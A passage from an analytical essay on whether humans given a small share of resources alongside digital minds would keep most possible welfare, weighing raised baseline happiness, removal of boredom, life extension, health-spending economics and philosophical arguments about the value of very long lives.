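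Other companies are still trying to raise anandamide levels. Psychiatric Times (2026) reported in May that SYT-510, a drug for generalised anxiety disorder, had entered a mid-stage trial. The drug slows the reuptake of anandamide and similar molecules rather than blocking FAAH.

Electrical stimulation of the brain can act on mood much more directly. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses a man who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. As his doctors turned up the voltage in a test, he became happier, until the highest setting overwhelmed him. He later asked for a setting slightly higher than his treatment required because it felt better, and his neurologist refused. The case shows that stimulation can make a person happier within minutes, but not whether it can keep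 them happier for decades. Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017) ran a randomised trial of stimulation in a different region for severe depression. After six months, patients whose devices were on did no better than patients whose devices were off.

Nobody can currently raise a healthy adult's baseline happiness reliably, because researchers know too little about how the brain produces moods. A civilisation able to build trillions of digital minds would presumably know much more.

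### Pearce's gradients of well-being

The philosopher David Pearce has argued since the 1990s that suffering is a biological problem that needs a biological solution. He wants to redesign human beings, and eventually other animals, so that their whole lives consist of "gradients of bliss". They would still have better and worse days, but their worst days would be better than our best ones. In Alexander's illustration, human feelings now range from −50 (tortured despair) to +50 (ecstasy), and Pearce would like them to range from +50 to +150. People would still get used to good and bad events, but they would return to a much higher baseline.

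The gradients are meant to answer the worry that happy people would do nothing. Someone in constant, uniform bliss would have no reason to do anything. But a person at +90 who expects to be at +110 after finishing a novel still has a reason to finish it, and the gain is the same 20 points as going from −10 to +10. Pearce adds that people could keep their present tastes, such as preferring Mozart to Morrissey.

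Cameron's life offers some support. She taught children with special needs, was known for her patience with the difficult ones, goes to political protests, and cries at sad films. But her drive could owe as much to her upbringing or her other genes as to these mutations. Fear of disaster may also motivate people in a way that the prospect of slightly less joy cannot, and no experiment has tested this in people whose entire range of happiness has shifted.

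Another objection is that some unhappiness is appropriate. Cameron's first husband killed himself, and she went back to work the day after the funeral. She says she isn't cold, but that terrible things happen and one has to cope. Many people would still want to be able to feel devastated when someone they love dies, and would regard happiness produced by a gene edit as not truly their own. Tess, a patient the psychiatrist Peter Kramer describes in *Listening to Prozac* (1993), felt the opposite about her antidepressant. She became confident and outgoing on it, and complained after coming off it that she was no longer herself. Cameron was born as she is, so the question of an earlier, truer self doesn't come up.

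These objections are reasons for a particular person to refuse a higher baseline or accept only a modest increase. None of them suggests that the person would need more resources.

### What a higher baseline does to the case for policy C

This example again uses the logarithmic curve with k at 1, and assumes that each human could consume 10¹⁰ times subsistence if humans had all the resources. Under policy C, humans have a ten-thousandth of the resources, so each consumes a million times subsistence. A year of life is then worth b + 13.8, compared with b + 23.0 if humans had everything.

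| Baseline, b | Policy C | Policy A | Fraction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 8.8 | 18.0 | 49% | 9.2 |
| 0 | 13.8 | 23.0 | 60% | 9.2 |
| 20 | 33.8 | 43.0 | 79% | 9.2 |
| 69 | 82.8 | 92.0 | 90% | 9.2 |

Raising b from 0 to 20 increases the fraction from 60% to about 79%. In the survey figures for income and happiness, each doubling of income goes with about 1.2 points out of 100, so 20 units of b correspond to roughly 35 points, enough to take someone from 65 to the top of the scale. On this curve, a person would have to become almost 500 million times richer to get the same benefit from money. Even a ten-point rise in baseline happiness would be worth as much as a 300-fold rise in income, mostly because extra income adds so little to happiness.

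Pearce's full proposal would go further. If his 100-point shift meant 100 points on the survey scale, it would add about 58 units and bring the fraction to almost 89%. This is only a rough indication, because his scale runs from torture to ecstasy and the survey's runs from feeling "Very bad" to feeling "Very good". Still, it suggests that a change to human nature could bring the fraction close to Shulman and Bostrom's 90% even without a ceiling on consumption.

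The table also shows a drawback of judging policy C by a fraction. Humans lose 9.2 units a year by not having everything, whatever their baseline. Raising the baseline makes this loss smaller in proportion, but the missing resources would be just as useful to them. Similarly, a government that drugged its citizens so that they minded poverty less would not have resolved their complaint about being poor.

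The fraction does matter if people could lose everything. Suppose humanity can either accept policy C or gamble on policy A, where losing means policy B and death. With b at 0, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above 60%. With b at 20, the chance must be above 79%, because happier people have more to lose by dying. But if the losers survive at subsistence level and stay just as cheerful, they keep b whatever happens, and the threshold returns to 60%. A higher baseline therefore strengthens the case for compromise only when the alternative puts lives or the baseline at risk.

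This assumes that humans with a ten-thousandth of the resources can afford the change. Shulman and Bostrom give two reasons why raising baseline happiness may be harder or riskier in biological humans than in newly designed digital minds. Humans might need brain surgery or elaborate, individually adjusted drugs, which could be expensive or impossible at first. A radical psychological change could also destroy a person's identity, or something else about human nature that they value, a risk that doesn't arise for a mind designed that way from the start.

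Neither reason supports giving humans a larger share. Surgery and drugs cost money, but under policy C in this example everybody has a million times subsistence every year, which should pay for even a very elaborate operation. Even a person with all the resources in the universe would face the threat to identity. The two reasons do support the claim that digital minds are more efficient at turning resources into happiness, which strengthens the digital minds' side of the argument.

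### Removing boredom instead

A different enhancement would leave a person's baseline happiness unchanged but stop them getting bored. Shulman and Bostrom point out that boredom and tolerance reduce the pleasure people get from repeated or continuous good things, and that hunger limits the pleasure of eating. Evolution favoured such limits because a contented animal that stopped looking for food would have reproduced less. Designers of digital minds could relax these limits, and perhaps doctors could do the same in humans.

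A person's tenth concert in a year might give a tenth as much pleasure as the first, the hundredth a hundredth as much, and so on. Someone who can afford ten concerts would then get 56% as much pleasure from them as someone who can afford a hundred. If neither ever got bored, the figure would be 10%. Removing boredom turns a nearly logarithmic curve into a straight line, which is the worst case for policy C. Even a small move towards a straight line matters. If welfare rose with the tenth root of consumption, humans with a ten-thousandth of resources would get 40% of the possible welfare, however rich the economy became.

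A person who never tires of things has a stronger claim to more of them, but only up to a point, because the time to enjoy them is limited. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has about 5,800 waking hours a year. With a million times subsistence, they could spend about 170 years' worth of subsistence on each of those hours. A ten-thousandth share would be too small only if the best pleasures cost more per hour than that. Some might, such as a private moon, but it's hard to see why pleasure itself should be so expensive once people know how the brain produces it.

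Pearce's version is therefore the convenient one for defenders of the small share, since it keeps the treadmill and only raises it.

There may also be pleasures more intense than any humans can now feel. Shulman and Bostrom offer an evolutionary argument for this. An animal that stays in a fire for a few seconds can lose all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much, so natural selection would have favored making the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. An engineered mind could feel pleasures as intense as the pain of the worst torture. If a human brain could be altered to feel them without needing more resources to run, this would be another way to raise b. But Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that a larger mind might contain a greater amount of maximally intense pleasure. If so, people could keep raising b by enlarging their brains, which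 would take more resources.

### If pleasure is only part of welfare

So far a happier person has counted as better off. Robert Nozick's experience machine is the standard challenge to this. Most people say they would not plug into a device that gave them wonderful experiences of a life they weren't living, which suggests they care about more than how they feel. On some theories, people are well off when they get what they want, so someone who wants to explore another galaxy and can't is worse off for it, however cheerful they are. On objective list theories, knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for a person in themselves.

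If pleasure makes up half of welfare, a rise in mood worth 20 units to a hedonist adds only 10, and humans with a ten-thousandth of resources get 72% of the possible welfare rather than 79%. The other goods that make up welfare could also require resources, unlike mood. Shulman and Bostrom note that many of these goods have no obvious upper limit, since a mind could always know more or sustain more and deeper friendships. Changing b does not satisfy people's desire for these goods.

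A higher baseline does, however, make additional years of life more valuable, because b is counted again for every year a person lives. Under policy C, an additional year is worth 13.8 units to a person with a baseline of 0 and 33.8 to a person with a baseline of 20. The happier person gains nearly two and a half times as much from another year, though no more from another house.

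## A person who stops ageing: what extra years cost and add

Radical life extension means medicine that stops or reverses ageing, so that people die mainly from accidents and other external causes. Bostrom estimates that people who had it would live for about 1,400 years on average. He assumes that their risk of dying each year would stay at 0.07% however old they got, which is within the 0.05% to 0.08% range for healthy 20- to 25-year-olds in rich countries.

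If the risk is the same every year, then

**expected years of life = 1 ÷ yearly risk of death.**

In a town of 10,000 ageless people where a newcomer replaces everybody who dies, a 0.07% annual risk of death would mean seven deaths a year. The residents would together live 10,000 years for every seven deaths, an average of about 1,430 years per death. Half of them would die within about 990 years, and 3% would live past 5,000.

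Bostrom estimates that the average person alive today has about 40 years left, and that stopping ageing would multiply T, the number of years in the formula for lifetime welfare, by about 35. He thinks this multiplier is conservative, because advanced medicine would presumably also reduce deaths from infections, accidents and suicide.

Partial success would achieve much less. Coey (2026), in an online essay about the economy after advanced AI, notes that 70-year-old Americans can expect to live about 15 more years, or about 50 if their risk of death stopped rising.

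### Why safety becomes so valuable

Halving the remaining risk, from 0.07% to 0.035%, would raise life expectancy from 1,430 years to 2,860. A second halving would raise it to 5,710. Each halving doubles life expectancy, so the second adds twice as many years as the first.

People who age can't benefit from safety in this way. Adult death rates double roughly every eight years of age, so halving someone's risk at every age gives them the risks of a person eight years younger and adds about eight years to their life. A second halving adds another eight. This is one reason it has been hard to keep lengthening lives through medicine once most children survive to adulthood.

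An ageless person also loses more expected life from the same risk of death. A one-in-10,000 chance of dying shortens expected life by about a day and a half for somebody with 40 years left, and by 52 days for somebody with 1,430 years left.

In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones estimate that preventing one death through extra health spending cost about $8.5 million for Americans aged 20 to 24 in 2000, or $155,000 for each year of life saved. If the person saved had 1,430 years ahead, the cost would be about $6,000 for each year. This comparison is rough, since Hall and Jones leave out accidents and homicides, which matter a lot at that age. But it suggests that ageless people would want to spend far more on staying alive than we do, and that they need not run out of useful ways to do it.

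### How to divide income between health and consumption

Hall and Jones also worked out how much a person should spend on health. In the simplest version of their model, a person has the same income every year and divides it between consumption, c, and health, h. Health spending determines the expected number of years, f(h), and consumption determines how good each year is, u(c). The person wants to make

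**f(h) × u(c)**

as large as possible. It is worth moving a dollar from consumption to health as long as the extra years add more lifetime welfare than the lost consumption takes away. At the best division the two are equal:

**f′(h) × u(c) = f(h) × u′(c).**

Here f′(h) is the number of years that one more dollar of health spending adds, and u′(c) is the yearly welfare that one more dollar of consumption adds. Rearranging gives

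**h ÷ c = [h × f′(h) ÷ f(h)] ÷ [c × u′(c) ÷ u(c)].**

Both expressions in square brackets are elasticities, and an elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. So the best ratio of health spending to consumption is the elasticity of years with respect to health spending, divided by the elasticity of yearly welfare with respect to consumption.

For example, suppose that 1% more health spending always adds 0.25% more years, and that yearly welfare follows the bounded curve 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of subsistence. (Hall and Jones use the same curve, in different units, in their main estimate.) The elasticity of this curve is 1/(c − 1). Somebody who consumes five times subsistence has an elasticity of 1/4, which equals the elasticity for health, so they should spend equal amounts on health and consumption. At 21 times subsistence the elasticity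 is only 1/20, and they should spend five times as much on health as on consumption.

| Income | Consumption | Health spending | Health share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 27 | 9 | 18 | 67% |
| 126 | 21 | 105 | 83% |

These numbers keep the arithmetic simple, but they give health shares far above those of any real country. They are meant only to show that the richer people are, the larger the share of their income they spend on extra years. In this calculation, the thousandth year is worth as much as the thirtieth. Bostrom also considers discounting later years, and Hall and Jones show that their result can still hold even if each extra year is worth less than the one before.

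This is a problem for policy C, under which humans keep 0.01% of all resources. The 90% estimate depends on the benefits of consumption levelling off quickly. But the faster they level off, the more reason people have to spend their money on living longer, if money can buy that.

In the earlier example, each person has a million times subsistence a year under policy C and would have 10¹⁰ times under policy A, where humans have everything. With the elasticity of 0.25, a person under policy C spends about 2,000 times subsistence on consumption and nearly all the rest on health. That consumption makes each year 99.95% as good as a year can be. But the health budget under policy A is about 10,000 times larger and buys ten times as many years, so policy C gives the person only 10% of the possible lifetime welfare. On the logarithmic curve the figure is 6%, compared with 60% when nobody can buy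 extra years.

Nobody knows whether an elasticity measured in today's hospitals would hold for people that rich. Hall and Jones's estimates are 0.25 to 0.40 for the very young and the middle-aged, but only 0.042 for the oldest. Even at 0.042, a ten-thousandfold difference in health spending would change the length of life by about a third.

### What Americans actually spend

Hall and Jones used the model to predict American health spending. In most of their simulations, the best share of output to spend on health exceeds 30% by 2050, roughly double the 15.4% they measured for 2000. The results range from 23% to 45%, depending mainly on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines and how much value people place on their lives.

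Actual spending has risen more slowly. Official estimates put the health share of US output at 18% in 2024, according to Advisory Board's *Charted* (2026). CRFB's *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise*, by a budget watchdog in Washington, gives the official projections, which are 18.4% for 2025 and 20.6% for 2034. A steady climb from 15.4% in 2000 to 30% in 2050 would have passed 22% by 2025. (Hall and Jones leave investment out of total output, which makes their shares slightly higher than the official ones.)

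The shortfall doesn't refute Hall and Jones, because they calculated what a country should spend, and Americans might be spending too little. But it does suggest that rising incomes alone won't push the health share up as fast as they expected. There is also evidence against them within the United States, where individuals' health spending rises much less than proportionally with their income, though Hall and Jones reply that insurance hides what people would choose for themselves. In their favour, the health share has risen in almost every rich country despite very different health systems, and they cite estimates that the value people put on their lives grows about twice as fast as income.

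Their result also depends on the shape of u. If welfare is close to a logarithm of consumption, as the happiness surveys suggest, the best health share in their simulations falls slightly over time, because extra consumption loses value too slowly to outweigh the falling returns to medical care. Those returns fall mainly because patients get old. In 2000, an extra year of life cost about $47,000 for people in their early sixties, $125,000 for people in their early eighties and $379,000 for people in their early nineties. An ageless person's body would never reach the ages at which an extra year costs so much, so the best health share could rise even if welfare is logarithmic.

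Coey thinks AI may yet prove Hall and Jones right. He argues that a problem absorbs a large share of income only if people value the solution highly and the problem is "neither too easy nor too hard". Society solves a problem that is too easy cheaply and spends its money on something else, while spending more on one that is too hard achieves nothing. He suspects that AI will move ageing from "too hard" to "achievable at considerable expense", and that a large and growing part of the economy will then go into extending lives.

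### The state of research on ageing

Stopping ageing is still too hard. American life expectancy rose from 68.2 years in 1950 to 76.9 in 2000, or about 1.7 years per decade. Hall and Jones note that this was only about half the pace of the previous fifty years, though they found no sign of a further slowdown between 1950 and 2000. Even when the share of spending that goes to health doubles in their simulations, life expectancy reaches only about 81.5 years by 2050.

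Kuruc and Manley calculate in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging* that less than 1% of US federal spending on medical research in 2022 went to the basic biology of ageing. Most medicine treats heart disease, cancer and dementia one at a time, although ageing is the main cause of all three. An old patient cured of one is still exposed to the others.

Mammals don't have to age as fast as most of them do. Naked mole-rats live up to ten times as long as most other rodents, and their risk of death seems to rise little or not at all with age. Kuruc and Manley also describe a population of opossums, isolated from most of its predators, that evolved to age more slowly within a few thousand years. The usual explanation is that natural selection only weakly favours maintaining the body when predators are likely to kill the animal early. Neither example shows that doctors could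 slow ageing in a human who is already an adult.

The best-known drug for slowing ageing in animals is rapamycin. Coey says it increased mouse lifespan by about 10% in the US government's testing programme, and describes this as the programme's strongest result. Kuruc and Manley put the increase in healthy lifespan at 25%. A 10% increase would add about eight years to a human life if the drug worked equally well in people. Kuruc and Manley point out that our bodies already repair themselves much better than those of mice, so the drug may well be less effective in people.

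Partial reprogramming is more ambitious. Shinya Yamanaka won a Nobel Prize in 2012 for using four genes to turn adult cells back into something like embryonic ones. A fully reprogrammed cell loses its specialised function and may become cancerous, so researchers try to switch on some of the genes for a limited time, hoping to make an old nerve cell behave like a young one.

The first treatment of this kind to reach human trials is ER-100, made by the Boston company Life Biosciences. The company announced in January that US regulators had cleared it for testing in diseases of the optic nerve (Life Biosciences, 2026). A virus carries three of the genes into cells at the back of the eye, and an antibiotic switches them on (Ledford, 2026, *World-first*). If the patient stops taking the antibiotic, the genes switch off. In 2020, the same three genes restored some vision in old mice and in mice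 with glaucoma.

The first results came in October. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reports that the treatment appeared safe in three patients and that two of them showed early signs of better vision. According to *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, these patients had the lowest dose and the results are from day 56, so nobody knows how long the improvement will last.

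Two out of three patients is very weak evidence that the treatment works, and treating an eye is very different from rejuvenating a whole body. The company's chief scientist told Ledford that it is working on "one age-related disease at a time" and not attempting whole-body rejuvenation. Matt Kaeberlein, a longevity researcher outside the company, thinks the potential for catastrophic side effects is high. That is a good reason to start with the eye, where side effects are less likely to be fatal.

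Even a successful trial might not show that a treatment slows ageing. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) describes a trial of a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Six "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from proteins, gave younger readings in the trial. But the proteins may look healthier only because the patients' lungs are recovering. To find out whether a treatment lengthens life, researchers have to wait and see how long people live.

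Kuruc and Manley conclude that research is too early for anyone to judge how hard the treatments will be to find. That seems right, though AI could shorten the search enormously. So nobody can yet say which side of Coey's range ageing will fall on.

### Cheap years and purchased years

Stopping ageing does not change how the policies compare, as long as everybody can afford the treatment. A treatment that cost a thousand times subsistence every year would be ruinous today, but it would take only a thousandth of what people have under policy C in the example.

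People can gain other extra years only by continuing to spend on safety. Each of these years costs the same if every doubling of that spending halves the remaining risk of death. The table shows this case and some in which spending reduces the risk less. It assumes that people spend the same fraction of their income on safety under both policies.

| What money does for length of life | Years under policy C, as a fraction of policy A |
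|---|---|
| Nothing, because no treatment exists | 100% |
| Buys a treatment that everybody can afford | 100% |
| Halves the risk with every thousandfold increase | 40% |
| Halves the risk with every tenfold increase | 6% |
| Halves the risk with every doubling | 0.01% |

If yearly welfare has a ceiling and people can still consume enough to stay near it, these are also roughly the fractions of lifetime welfare. So money can undermine the 90% estimate even if it isn't very good at buying years. Policy C would give people 90% of the years on a curve like this only if halving the risk took a 10²⁶-fold increase in spending.

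History gives some reason to think that stopping ageing could be cheap. Kuruc and Manley compare ageing today with infectious disease in the mid-19th century, which caused most deaths even in the richest countries and which nobody knew how far medicine could reduce. Vaccines and antibiotics then helped to double life expectancy in just over a century, at very little cost per person. But ageing involves many kinds of damage, including faulty mitochondria, clumps of protein and a shrinking supply of stem cells, so an ageless body might need constant repair rather than a few lasting treatments. Even so, the cost of repairing a human body probably has a limit, and a million times subsistence a year would probably cover it.

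A treatment that stopped ageing could pay for part of itself. Kuruc and Manley estimate that delaying ageing by 20 years would eventually raise income per person by more than 50%. They attribute about half of this gain to a larger share of the population being able to work, and most of the rest to a larger population being more productive. In an economy where digital minds do nearly all the work, most of this gain would disappear, but people would still save the cost of caring for the old.

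An ageless person could still die at 1,400 of something other than ageing, such as a car crash, and it may always be possible to pay to make that slightly less likely. Rich people could live in sturdier houses, travel in safer vehicles, and keep a surgical team nearby. Coey's condition seems most likely to hold for this kind of spending, even if a cure for ageing itself turns out to be cheap.

However, no individual can buy protection from some dangers, such as a war that destroys civilisation. Suppose that these shared disasters give everybody a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year. Even the richest person then can't expect to live longer than a million years. Suppose also that somebody who spends one times subsistence a year on safety has an additional 0.07% annual risk of dying in an accident, and that every doubling of spending halves this risk. A person who can spend a million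 times subsistence a year has almost no risk of a fatal accident and can expect to live for over 99.9% of the million years.

If each halving instead takes a tenfold increase in spending, the same person gets only 14% of the years they would have under policy A. So policy C does well when personal safety is very cheap, and also when spending can't improve it at all. Humans would be worse off without the other 99.99% of resources in the cases between these two.

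Digital minds would also want to prevent wars and asteroid impacts, and under policy C they have nearly all the resources to do so. Humans would therefore need to use their own small share only for protection against dangers that digital minds don't face, such as pandemics.

### A yearly income or a fixed fund

So far, people have received an income every year for as long as they live, so someone who lives longer also receives income for the extra years. Sunlight works like this, since someone who lives another century receives another century of it.

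The main drawback of longer lives in this case is that more people have to share the income. If about 130 million babies were born each year, as now, and everybody lived for 1,430 years, the population would eventually level off at about 186 billion. That is about 23 times today's population, so each person's share would be about 23 times smaller. On the logarithmic curve, with the same total resources as before, this lowers the fraction that people get under policy C from 60% to 54%. The actual effect would probably be smaller, because Kuruc and Manley expect the world's population to start shrinking this century, and a modest delay in ageing would only slow that decline.

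Other resources are like a fund that people use up. A tonne of fuel can be burned only once, so a person who lives twice as long needs twice as much. Suppose that each human's whole share under policy C were a fund containing enough for a million years at subsistence. An ageless person with a 0.07% yearly risk of death could spend a hundred times subsistence every year for 10,000 years, and would have about a one in 1,100 chance of living long enough to exhaust the fund. Unless people can make themselves far safer than that, nearly all of them would die long before the fund ran out.

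Policy C gives humans a ten-thousandth of everything in the reachable universe, and biological people may never exhaust it. On the estimate given earlier, the whole universe's resources could support about 10²⁵ ordinary lifetimes for each person now alive, so a ten-thousandth would support 10²¹. The last stars will burn out in roughly a hundred trillion years, or about 10¹² lifetimes. A person who lives one year per calendar year would run out of time long before running out of resources, even with no risk of death. If each extra year uses the same amount of resources, longer lives therefore threaten policy C only if the human share is much smaller than this or a mind can fit many years of experience into one calendar year.

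Somebody with a smaller fund and almost no risk of death would have to choose between better years and more of them. If yearly welfare is 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of subsistence, they get the most lifetime welfare by consuming exactly twice subsistence each year. Each year is then only half as good as it could be, but the extra years more than make up for this. Total welfare is again proportional to resources.

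The result is even stranger for a cheerful person. If baseline happiness, b, adds 1 or more to the value of every year, the best plan is to live at bare subsistence for as long as the fund lasts. Someone who could have a thousand years of luxury should instead choose a hundred thousand cheerful years at subsistence. Few people would, which is a reason to doubt that the value of a life is simply the number of years multiplied by how good each one is.

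## A person who lives a thousand years: whether later centuries are worth as much

Under the formula for lifetime welfare, a person who lives 35 times as long gets 35 times as much welfare. This is why the possibility of buying extra years weakened the case for policy C so much. If the ninth century of a life is worth far less than the first, that possibility weakens the case less, because humans who can't afford the late centuries lose little by missing them.

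### The Makropulos case

In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that any human who lived long enough would end up like Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek and an opera by Leoš Janáček. She is more than 300 years old and has not aged since her father, a court physician, tested an elixir of life on her in the sixteenth century. "In the end it is the same," she says, "singing and silence." She no longer enjoys anything, and she refuses another dose of the elixir and dies.

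Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. People have conditional desires only on the assumption that they will be alive; somebody who hopes to die soon can still want painkillers in the meantime. A categorical desire, such as wanting to bring up a child or see the world, is a reason to stay alive. Elina has no categorical desires left, because everything that could make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her.

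Finding new things to want might prevent boredom, but on Williams's view it wouldn't necessarily make an endless life worth wanting. He thought a person has reason to want such a life only if she would still be the one living it and it offers something for the desires she has now. If her character stays fixed, she will eventually run out of things that such a character could want. If it keeps changing, she may never be bored, but it becomes unclear why she should look forward to that future as her own.

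The philosopher Aaron Smuts objected that most of us already live with a slowly changing set of overlapping desires. Someone who gives up the guitar at 30 and takes up gardening at 50 is still the same person. Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, thinks a stronger version of the argument survives this objection. Each categorical desire lasts a finite time, and a person can pursue only finitely many of them, so someone who lives forever must run out. Even so, Gorman concludes that some people with an unusual psychology might enjoy immortality, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

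Comparing a finite supply with an infinite life can't show whether the supply would last 300 years or a billion. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, find 300 years far too short for everyone to lose interest in life. An ageless person could also stop the treatment and grow old, which makes Gorman's bet much less frightening.

### Pleasures that bear repeating

John Martin Fischer's best-known reply to Williams distinguishes pleasures that people don't want to repeat, such as proving to yourself that you can climb a particular mountain, from repeatable ones, such as good food, music, sex and prayer. Fischer argues that repeatable pleasures could keep giving a person a reason to live, given enough variety and enough time between repetitions. Another philosopher, Corliss Lamont, wrote that he still loved water after drinking it for 62 years.

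Hardly anybody stays alive in order to drink water. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin have better examples, such as writing novels, keeping up friendships and curing diseases. They think their opponents picture life as a library with a fixed number of books, when people keep writing new ones. A reader who returns to an old book after another century of experience may also get something new from it. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) adds the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works and may never finish.

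Some of these projects might not last, because digital minds could cure the diseases long before a human researcher turned 900. Friendship and reading seem more likely to last. The growing library also fits Trammell's model of new products, in which the ceiling on welfare rises with the range of goods. Most repeatable pleasures are cheap, so Fischer's reply gives no reason to think that a person would need a larger yearly income in their ninth century of life than in their first.

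Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote the philosopher Connie Rosati, who thinks that whether a very long life becomes boring depends on the person. Some people find almost everything interesting, and others have narrow interests and bore easily. That seems right, so boredom is a reason to expect later centuries to be worth less for some people, but not to cap T for everybody.

### How much less Bostrom's model counts later years

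Bostrom (2026) asks how large a risk of death from superintelligent AI people should accept for the chance to stop ageing. He estimates that a person who stopped ageing could expect to live another 1,400 years, 35 times the 40 years an average person has left. If every year counts equally, a risk of up to 97% would be acceptable. He then adds diminishing returns and a yearly discount, which make later years count for less.

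For diminishing returns, he makes the value of a life of x years proportional to

**x^(1 − γ),**

where γ (gamma) is the curvature, which he sets at 0.26. A life 35 times as long is then worth 35^0.74, or about 14 times as much. Bostrom's justification is that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left. On this curve, doubling those years makes them worth only 1.67 times as much, so the toss is a bad bet. The figure of 0.26 comes from health economists' estimates of how people value length of life. The range he cites would make the longer life worth between 10 and 20 times as much.

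But a person with this curve should still accept a coin toss between dying now and living 2.6 times as long, which many people would also refuse. Bostrom also tries a curve with a ceiling. He reports that it usually fits the data less well, but the data concern lives of ordinary length. If his version of that curve applied directly to years, a guaranteed life of 1,400 years would be worth over 99% as much as one of 14,000. As with income and happiness, studies of people as they are now can't rule out a ceiling far beyond anything they have experienced.

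The yearly discount has a much larger effect. Bostrom's medium rate is 3%, so a year that is 23 years away counts half as much as this one. If the risk of death is constant,

**discounted years of life = 1 ÷ (yearly risk of death + discount rate).**

A person with 40 expected years of life has a 2.5% yearly risk of death. Adding a 3% discount rate gives 1 ÷ 0.055, or about 18 discounted years. A person with 1,400 expected years gets about 33, or 1.8 times as many, and living forever with no risk would add less than one more discounted year. Bostrom applies the curvature after discounting, which lowers the ratio from 1.8 to about 1.5.

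The table uses an earlier example, in which humans with all the resources could expect to live ten times as long as humans with a ten-thousandth of them. In the table, these life expectancies are 14,000 and 1,400 years, and every year is about equally good.

| How later years count | 1,400 years compared with 40 | Policy C, as a fraction of policy A |
|---|---|---|
| All equally | 35 times | 10% |
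| Curvature of 0.26 | 14 times | 18% |
| Discount of 1.5% a year | 2.5 times | 96% |
| Discount of 3% a year | 1.8 times | 98% |

Even a 1.5% discount brings policy C above Shulman and Bostrom's 90%, while the curvature barely helps. So the case for policy C depends on whether there is a good reason to discount.

Bostrom's rate represents what economists call pure time preference, which means caring less about something simply because it is further away. He counts the chance of dying first separately. Many people do choose this way, but that doesn't make their later years any worse. At 3%, year 900 counts for about two trillionths as much as this year, yet the person who reaches it will presumably enjoy life as much as people do now. The discount measures how strongly people today want those years, not how good the years will be, so it is a poor reason to accept policy C if the aim is to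 measure lifetime welfare.

### Objections to counting added years

Bostrom considers the view that a human is like a cup that about seventy years of life can fill. That would be ideal for policy C, since nobody would gain much from living a thousand years. He suspects that people hold this view because old age now brings illness, loneliness and the loss of friends, none of which need apply to someone who stays young. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, most of whom valued extra time highly even in bad conditions. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

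Critics of the paper object that it values years only by their number and quality, when people also want their children to be happy, humanity to survive, and the world to remain one they understand. A person born in 1990 might find the year 2900 comfortable but incomprehensible. Bostrom replies that old people's concern for their grandchildren and young people's concern for their grandparents may roughly cancel out. This matters for his question about timing, but it doesn't address the objection that people want to understand the world they live in.

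Another criticism is that the added years might be terrible. Whoever controls advanced AI could keep other people alive in servitude, and such a life would be worse the longer it lasted. T multiplies bad years as well as good ones, so a longer life is a benefit only if most of it is worth living.

### When connections with the later self fade

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers a better reason to discount later centuries. Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits. These connections come in degrees. You probably have far more of them with yourself a year ago than with yourself at age six. A chain of strong connections can run through a whole life even if the start and end of that life have almost nothing in common. Parfit thought it could be rational to care less about a distant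 part of your own future if few connections reach that far.

In *Survival and Identity* (1976), the philosopher David Lewis imagined how the biblical Methuselah would change over his 969 years of life. New memories crowd out old ones, so at his death he remembers hardly anything from before he was 839. His opinions and character have also changed almost completely several times.

Jeff McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) uses the same idea to measure what a person has at stake. The strength of someone's time-relative interest in a future good depends on how good it will be and how closely the person is now connected to the future self who will enjoy it. McMahan used this to explain why a newborn's death seems less bad for the newborn than a 20-year-old's death does for the 20-year-old, even though the newborn loses more years. He also imagined a 20-year-old with a fatal disease whose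 only cure would erase all memories and radically change the patient's character, but would allow sixty more happy years. Many people would hesitate to take it, which suggests that they don't regard those years as fully their own.

If a person's connection to their future self halves every 46 years, the effect is the same as a 1.5% annual discount, and policy C gives people 96% of what they have at stake. Bostrom's 3% rate would require the connection to halve every 23 years. That seems too fast, since many people at 63 still have the friends and opinions they had at 40.

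But this result assumes that the connection eventually fades to nothing. Suppose a tenth of it is permanent, perhaps a few childhood memories and a sense of humour, while the rest halves every 46 years. A 1,400-year life is then worth about seven times as much as a 40-year one, and policy C gives people only 14% of what they could have had. Nobody knows how much of a person would last a thousand years, and a treatment that stopped ageing might be combined with one that preserved memory.

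A milder form of Williams's dilemma applies here. New interests and forgetting both protect a person from boredom, but they gradually weaken the connection with the past. 1000-Word Philosophy suggests that people who forgot they had satisfied a desire could pursue it again. For example, a person could reread a favourite novel every century as if for the first time, but only by losing the memory of loving it.

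A person in year 900 of their life will care about year 901 as much as we care about next year. If people today accept a small share of resources because they hardly care about their later selves, they are deciding for later selves who would object. Time-relative interests measure what people have at stake today, but a division of resources meant to last thousands of years should also count what they will have at stake later.

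In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen take the opposite view of how far ahead a person's self-interest extends. They define prudential longtermism as the claim that our acts affect a person's expected well-being mainly through their effects in the far future. Their argument relies on a small chance of anti-ageing treatments and of uploading, though whether an upload is the same person is a separate problem. For example, a 1% chance of living a million years adds 10,000 years to a person's life expectancy.

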